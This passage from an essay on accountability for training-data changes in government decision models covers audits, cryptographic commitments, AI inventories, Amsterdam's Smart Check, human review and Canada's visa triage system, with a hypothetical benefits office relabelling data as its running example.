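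When an office cannot release its records, it can run tests designed by outsiders and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. An auditor could ask the benefits office to match its training file against its payment records and count the mismatches by area and direction of change. The totals would show 200 southern refusals changed to grants and 200 northern grants changed to refusals, which would reveal the relabelling without identifying any applicant. The auditor could request a retraining comparison in the same way.

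The result depends on what the auditor asks. If the auditor asked only for grant rates in the training file, the office would truthfully report that they were equal. Kroll and colleagues describe testing a system only through its inputs and outputs as the least powerful method, because it reveals little about untested cases or why two similar cases came out differently. An auditor who can first read the change log and the training code will design much better tests.

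Totals can also reveal private facts. Suppose someone asks how many of a village's 41 applicants the office refused, then asks again leaving out those over 80. If only one applicant is over 80, the difference between the answers shows whether she was refused. The office can decline to answer questions about small groups or slightly alter its figures, but both make it harder to find a problem that affects few people.

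The remaining weakness is that the office does the counting. Fahey and Castro Fernandez propose that government agencies share data through a data escrow, in which an intermediary combines data from several holders, runs agreed calculations and releases only the agreed results. Immigration officials, for example, could find out whether a particular person had a relevant conviction without gaining access to an entire crime database. One of the two developed the technique, partly so that companies could train models on one another's data without transferring the raw files.

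The same arrangement might suit audits. The office would deposit its original and changed files, and the intermediary would run the auditor's tests and keep a record of them. Someone would have to pay for the intermediary and keep it secure. The arrangement would offer little protection if the engineer had altered the "original" file before the office deposited it.

### Proving that the office followed its procedure

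An office can use cryptography to make later changes to its training data detectable without first showing anyone the data. The basic tool, which Kroll and colleagues recommend, is a commitment. The office runs the training file and a secret random number through a standard function that produces a short string of characters, then publishes the string with the date. The secret number prevents anyone from working out the contents by trying likely files. If a tribunal later obtains the file and the number, it can repeat the calculation. If the office has changed even one label since publishing the string, the new string will not match.

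A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a statement about the committed material is true without revealing the material. Kroll and colleagues want to use such tools to show that an office used the same policy for everyone, that it fixed the policy before knowing who would apply, and that no interested party could control any random choices. The northern applicant could verify, without seeing the model, that her score of 0.58 came from the same model the office used for everyone else.

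A proof of training would apply the same idea to an earlier stage, showing that the published training code, run on the committed file with the committed seed, produced the model now in use. The office could add a proof that the changed file differs from the original in exactly 400 labels, 200 in each direction. Together, the two proofs would rule out further unannounced changes.

They would not show that the announced change was a good one. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. Even a flawless proof that the engineer flipped 400 labels as planned would not show whether the northern grants deserved to be reversed. A proof also reveals nothing done before the first commitment, so the office should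 make that commitment when it copies the records out of its case system, before any engineer starts work.

In 2026 the simple version is ready for ordinary use, since a laptop can compute a commitment to 10,000 rows in less than a second. Proofs of training are much less practical. The software has to account for the arithmetic of the whole training process, so the computing required grows with the model and the data. Cryptographers have built these proofs for simple models and fairly small neural networks, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the training itself. Kroll and colleagues had already cautioned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications.

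A benefits office with a simple formula is about the easiest case for a proof, and a large language model is among the hardest. Most offices would probably get better value from publishing commitments and letting a trusted auditor, bound by confidentiality, open the files and repeat the training. Unlike a proof, this exposes the private data to the auditor, but the auditor can also ask whether the change made sense.

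### What registers and suppliers' statements contain

Most outsiders have to rely on what agencies and suppliers choose to write about themselves. The US government publishes an inventory of federal AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examines how the descriptions of individual systems changed between releases. Many entries had no lasting identification number, so the researchers matched them by title and description and checked uncertain pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

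For 548 of these, agencies had to describe the data in both years. The study found that 140 entries gained a description and 46 lost one. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the gains, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 34 of the losses. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the features. A year later it left those answers blank, though nothing in the inventory indicated that the system had changed.

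Agencies also moved systems out of the category with the strictest reporting duties. Of 272 uses they had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025, which exempted them from questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Agencies classified 28 of the 44 directly as "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave none for 18 of them.

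The inventory can therefore mislead someone looking for data changes. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score, used in managing individual cases, listed country of origin among its demographic features in 2024 but not in 2025. The department gave no explanation. It may have retrained the model without that feature or only rewritten the entry. Das and colleagues relied on published entries and may have missed systems that agencies renamed, but neither limitation explains the blanks in the entries they matched.

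They recommend assigning permanent identification numbers, keeping earlier versions visible, and giving a reason for every reclassification. These measures are inexpensive and would resemble the change log described above. Until governments adopt them, outsiders can keep their own copies. For example, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) assembled and released 101 agencies' statements, which researchers could compare with later versions.

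Many agencies buy their systems and can report only what they know about them. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 "FactSheets" that suppliers completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local American public bodies. Each form has 23 open questions on topics such as training data and performance. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, and the team interviewed 19 people who supplied, bought or reviewed such systems.

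Twenty-two of the 39 forms received the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another wrote only that customers' staff had trained the model. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results. Suppliers did better at explaining what their products were for, with 16 earning the top score.

The interviews help explain the gap. The coalition makes many of the forms public and searchable, so suppliers treat them partly as advertising. Suppliers also worry that competitors will obtain technical details through freedom of information requests. Some build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, and few local governments have the expertise to judge whether it is accurate.

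Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation with a supplier but should not replace audits, trials or testing. They studied voluntary statements. A legal duty such as the AI Act's might produce better answers, if someone checks them.

### A published method in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau also alters records, and its 2020 count suggests how much an agency can disclose while protecting the people in its files. According to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), the bureau used differential privacy, which adds small amounts of random noise to the data before publication to make people harder to identify. This replaced data swapping, in which the bureau exchanged some households' records between areas.

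The bureau had kept the details of its swapping secret because they could have helped someone undo the protection. Differential privacy stays effective even when outsiders know exactly how it works. The bureau could therefore publish its method and settings, including the number that determines how much noise the program adds, while keeping the original answers confidential. Researchers can use this information to estimate how far a published figure may be from the true one.

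The benefits office could be as open about its relabelling as the bureau is about the noise it adds to census data, but the relabelling would need a stronger justification. The noise is random and protects the people counted, whereas the relabelling deliberately makes grants more likely in one area and less likely in another.

Openness did not prevent a legal challenge. In September 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law firm, sued in Tampa on behalf of Republican groups. Associated Press' *GOP effort to add House seats in Florida through census lawsuit* (2026) reports the groups' claim that the census methods had undercounted Florida and deprived it of two seats in Congress. The groups objected to the noise and to the way the bureau had filled in missing data about people in group quarters, such as student dormitories and nursing homes. The objection to the noise is weak where seats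 are concerned, because the bureau added none to the state population totals that determine how many seats each state gets, but filling in missing people could affect those totals.

Three judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, but let them file a new complaint. The government asked the court to dismiss that one too, arguing in *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that it came years after officials had completed the census and divided up the seats. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the judges dismissed the new complaint in July for lack of standing, meaning that the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue.

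The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court. In their *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), they ask, among other questions, whether they had four years to sue or six. Both dismissals were based on who may sue and when, so the judges did not decide whether the bureau's methods were lawful.

Even if the benefits office published everything about the relabelling, its applicants could face the same obstacles. They would have to act in time and show that the change had harmed them personally. The description of the method would not help them show that harm, but a retraining comparison could identify the applicants who would almost certainly have been paid without the change.

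## Who approves a change and how a person can contest it

A change log and a retraining comparison can show how the benefits office changed its training data and who was worse off as a result, but neither requires anyone to justify the change. A supplier wrote the relabelling software, an engineer ran it, a manager wanted equal grant rates, and a caseworker signed the northern applicant's refusal. Each of them can truthfully tell the applicant that someone else made part of the decision.

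### Who could answer for a data change

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers. In 2022 Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues updated them for machine learning. All four could arise in the office's relabelling.

| Barrier | How it could arise at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Many hands | Supplier, engineer, manager and caseworker each did only part of the work |
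| "Bugs" | Staff describe her refusal as one of the errors that every statistical model makes |
| The computer as scapegoat | Staff blame the algorithm, or the random choices in its training |
| Ownership without liability | The supplier keeps its method secret and disclaims responsibility for the results |

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that detects tumours with 94 percent accuracy. Its engineers can dismiss any missed tumour as part of the expected 6 percent. That excuse doesn't fit the relabelling well, because an engineer flipped the labels on purpose. The office could still blame chance for some refusals, sometimes correctly, because retraining alone changes some decisions.

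Suppliers can also shift the blame to the people who use a system. The caseworker is easy to blame because her name is on the letter, but she knew nothing about the relabelling and could not have undone it. The engineer knew about it but may not have decided its purpose. The manager who accepted the model is probably the best person to name as accountable, because she could have asked for test results, refused to launch it or ordered a new one.

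Cooper and colleagues also recommend strict liability for some harms, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, without proof of fault. A supplier that had to compensate people for undisclosed data changes would have a reason to disclose them. But compensation would not give a claimant an explanation of the decision, and she would still have to show that the change was the reason she did not get the grant.

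### Approval before the model goes live

Boswell and Prakash want express legislation, after thorough public consultation, for any AI that makes decisions. Legislators could specify whether an office may equalise grant rates between groups, and how closely, but not sensibly which 400 labels to flip. An agency could settle more of the detail through notice and comment, by publishing a proposal and answering objections. In Arkansas, though, that procedure gave disabled people a hearing but not more hours of care. The quickest form of approval is a signature from a named official who has seen the test results.

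Preparing a training file involves thousands of technical choices. No legislature or public meeting could review them all, and most don't need that scrutiny. An office could seek approval only for changes that use a protected characteristic or alter many decisions, and log the rest.

The relabelling shows why both criteria are necessary. The first would miss it because postcode area is not a protected characteristic. The second would catch it because retraining on the relabelled data changed 400 decisions, compared with 120 when retraining with a new random seed. The legislation should set the limit for the second criterion, since that number determines how much engineers can do on their own.

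An engineer could stay under the limit by flipping 20 labels a month for 20 months, so the office should compare each new model with the last approved one, not just last month's. If the office retrains often, approving a method and a maximum effect makes more sense than approving every file. The first approval should also cover the decision to use the original labels. Otherwise an office could avoid scrutiny by leaving a discriminatory file unchanged.

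### What Amsterdam's clients' council advised

Amsterdam tried putting a model to the people it would affect. When its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 members, advised the city to stop Smart Check, it gave three reasons, according to openresearch.amsterdam:

- treating age, among other facts, as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory;
- processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate;
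- the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped some features and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it carried on with the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may have been right, but if the city expected a refusal and went ahead anyway, it was consulting the council rather than asking for its approval.

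The official in charge stopped the project 20 months after the clients' council gave its advice, and elected city councillors agreed the following April. The city's research platform credits citizen participation with a crucial role. That seems overstated, because the official's stated reason was that, after the pilot, the city could not rule out discrimination. The clients' council had feared this, but its advice had not prevented the pilot.

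The main question about the reweighting was whether the city should try to make wrongful investigations equally common among Western and non-Western applicants, even if that meant more wrongful investigations of parents. The clients' council had left before the reweighting, but its members could have answered this question without a statistician.

The city abolished the clients' council in January 2024. The only reason given in its official notice is that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members, which can give advice without being asked. The mayor and aldermen must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but they need not follow it.

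The mayor and aldermen also appoint the members, and nobody who sat on the old council may join. The explanatory note says this gives other people a turn, which is reasonable, but it also excludes the members who studied Smart Check. In October 2025, the city opened membership to people whom the mayor and aldermen consider to have relevant experience or expertise, while reserving at least six seats for clients and their representatives (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

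Rotterdam instead has a panel of academics, the Algoritmeadviesraad (algorithm advisory council), which started in 2022 with experts on the use of algorithms in cities. Such a panel is more likely than benefit recipients to foresee that reweighting by nationality could harm parents, but recipients know better what an unannounced home visit is like. A large data change calls for both kinds of knowledge. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that when a system later causes harm, its makers can blame the affected people who helped design it.

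### What a refused applicant would need

Suppose nobody sought approval, and the northern applicant wants to argue that the relabelling decided her case. She would need:

1. notice that a model had affected her claim;
2. notice that someone had changed the training data, and how;
3. both versions of the file, or a retraining comparison by someone she trusts;
4. her own results from the models trained on each version;
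5. an expert to explain them;
6. a legal rule that the change broke;
7. a tribunal with the power to examine the data and order more than a fresh look at her claim.

Most people would get no further than the second item. For the sixth, an applicant might look to a West Virginia case. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes how a supplier's secret algorithm cut a disabled woman's Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer stay in her family home. The court agreed that this violated due process, because the supplier had used no "ascertainable standards" and given no "individualized rationale". The applicant could argue that an unannounced relabelling has the same defects.

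### Why individual appeals miss the pattern

If 100 northern applicants each had a 45 percent chance of a grant with the original data and a 30 percent chance after the relabelling, the office would pay about 30 of them instead of about 45, and the group would lose about 15 grants. But if a tribunal requires any refused applicant to show that she would probably have received a grant without the change, she will fail, because her original chance was below 50 percent.

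An appeal can succeed without correcting what caused the problem. Idaho's staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, but the formula stayed the same. Tribunals review one case at a time, and only for people who appeal. People who gained from a data change have no reason to complain, so tribunals don't see their cases.

A group can share the cost of an expert and challenge the system itself. Katyal describes how Houston teachers did this after a company's secret algorithm for scoring their performance led to 12 dismissals with little explanation. Experts with access to the source code concluded that teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. The court accepted that a general explanation was not enough for a teacher to challenge a score, and the case settled a few months later.

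Cooper and colleagues note that the people harmed may lack standing to bring a group action, or may not form a group that a court will certify. A retraining comparison could help by identifying everyone whose chance of a grant had fallen, but it would also identify the 230 people who gained. An order to restore the original labels would harm future applicants like them, so a court might have to hear from both groups.

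Katyal proposes bodies with court-like powers, independent of whoever built the system, for cases where a lawsuit is too difficult. Such a body would be particularly useful for data changes if it could open an inquiry without a complaint, since the people affected seldom know they have grounds for one.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Offices often answer such worries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. According to Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checks the model's flag, a second investigates and a third decides. These steps might prevent a wrongful refusal, but by then the applicant may already have gone through a needless investigation.

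Reviewers who can see a model's recommendation do not always follow it, but the research does not support much confidence that they depart from it in the right cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk score 70 percent of the time. Some judges did better than the algorithm. In sentencing, however, race was among the factors that predicted a departure, and Black defendants received longer sentences, which may reflect the judges' own bias.

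*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If that holds in a benefits office, reviewers will be least likely to intervene for the applicants who most need it.

Two summaries of a well-known experiment disagree about whether a risk score made people's predictions more accurate. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to assess defendants before trial, with or without a risk score. *Man and machine* reports that the score made their predictions more accurate, though still much less accurate than the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the score did not improve accuracy and sometimes widened racial disparities. Neither account shows participants reliably improving on the score. A meta-analysis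 of 22 observational studies rated the strength of the wider evidence as low, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also sets out conditions for better review. Reviewers need to know that they may override the model, must not suffer for doing so when managers count cases per hour, and should train on cases known to be wrong. They also need to see what drove a score and how certain it is. These conditions are sensible, but they would not expose a data change. Even when all of them are met, a caseworker sees only one applicant's income, rent and score, and nothing in that file shows that an engineer flipped 400 labels.

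The promise that caseworkers have the final say is a "comforting but shaky reassurance", according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International also considers human review an insufficient safeguard, and recommends that states ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security.

### Consent, final grants and blind review

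Boswell and Prakash proposed a scheme that would hide the model's answer from the human reviewer. They would limit AI to matters such as licences and visas, and to small civil claims. Each applicant would choose whether to let the model consider her case. If she agreed and the model granted it, the grant would be final. If the model refused, her file would be mixed with those of applicants who did not consent, and a human would decide it without knowing that the model had refused.

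If 600 people in 1,000 cases consent and the model grants half of those 600 cases, the 300 grants stand. Humans decide the 300 cases the model refused and the 400 in which the person did not consent. That is 700 cases, 30 percent fewer than if humans decided them all. Reviewers cannot tell which files the model refused, but they can work out that it refused 300 of the 700, or 43 percent.

If the model receives a share c of all cases and grants a share g of those, it removes the need for a share cg of human decisions. The model has already refused a share c(1 − g)/(1 − cg) of the files that reviewers receive.

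| Cases sent to the model | Of those, granted | Human decisions saved | Reviewers' files already refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 23% |

If the grant rate stays the same, sending more cases to the model saves more work but makes the review less blind. At 82 percent, a reviewer could safely assume that the model had refused almost any file she received. The scheme works much better where most applications succeed, as the last row shows.

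Consent creates a problem that Boswell and Prakash do not discuss. An applicant who agrees gets two chances instead of one, and the only drawback is some delay, so a well-advised applicant would always agree. If everyone did, every file in the human pool would be one that the model had refused. Reviewers could then infer the refusal, and the review would not really be blind. Their paper does allow for a limit on the number of cases the model decides. The office could enforce one by sending a random selection of consenting applicants straight to a human, and the limit, rather than consent, would then keep the review blind.

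The scheme would be a real improvement for the northern applicant. The relabelling would still lower her score, but a human would assess her claim without seeing the score. She would not need to know about the data change or prove anything. But she would depend on the reviewer's fairness, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own biases.

The scheme does not catch wrongful grants, because nobody reviews grants once they are made. In the retraining comparison, 230 decisions changed to grants and 170 changed to refusals. The new grants would stand automatically, while humans would reconsider the new refusals and probably reverse some. A relabelling meant to keep the number of grants steady could therefore raise spending without any reviewer seeing why.

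An office could correct this by having people check a random sample of grants. Canada's immigration department does something similar for a different tool, which applies rules written by its staff. The department's published assessment of that tool (IRCC, 2023) describes ongoing quality checks on whether officers would reach the same positive decisions as the tool.

### Canada's visa triage

The closest real counterpart to Boswell and Prakash's scheme is the system Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses for visitor visas. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, it began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in 2022 the department added a model for all other countries. The system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications, but only officers can refuse an application. After the system approves eligibility,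 an officer checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's impact assessment and an outside review of the system. Officers do not learn the model's rules or its analysis of a file. But according to a statement in Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, applications without automatic approval go to an officer for review, so an officer who has to decide eligibility can infer that the system did not approve the application. This is less damaging than knowing that a model had refused the applicant, since it may mean only that the case was not routine.

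The model is a decision tree, which the department kept because it is easier to explain than the complex models the outside reviewers suggested trying. Refusals are relatively rare in the past cases, so the developers changed the training data by under-sampling, leaving out some of the more common cases to balance it. Unless they adjusted for this, the model would have learned from data in which refusals were more frequent than in reality, and would probably approve fewer people automatically.

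The outside review discloses the under-sampling, but an applicant would struggle to find out how it affected her. Only nine of the impact assessment's 65 risk questions require a full explanation. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of when officers overrode the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It refers to bias testing by gender but contains little about nationality or wealth.

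Das and colleagues also read what applicants wrote on the discussion site Reddit. One described a friend whom Canada had refused a visa for a four-hour stop between flights. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stay, and the writer asked, "Is this not enough?" Others wondered whether holding an American visa would help. The posts show people guessing at the criteria from each other's results, which is a poor basis for contesting a decision. They cannot show how the model treated anyone, and only about 5 percent of the posts collected dealt specifically with visitor visas.

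The system speeds up cases it classifies as routine, so a data change that narrowed that category could leave an applicant waiting months longer with no decision to appeal. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive decisions, but this rating does not account for the harm caused by delays. One applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Others were trying to bring their parents to Canada in time for a birth, or to take up a job offer.
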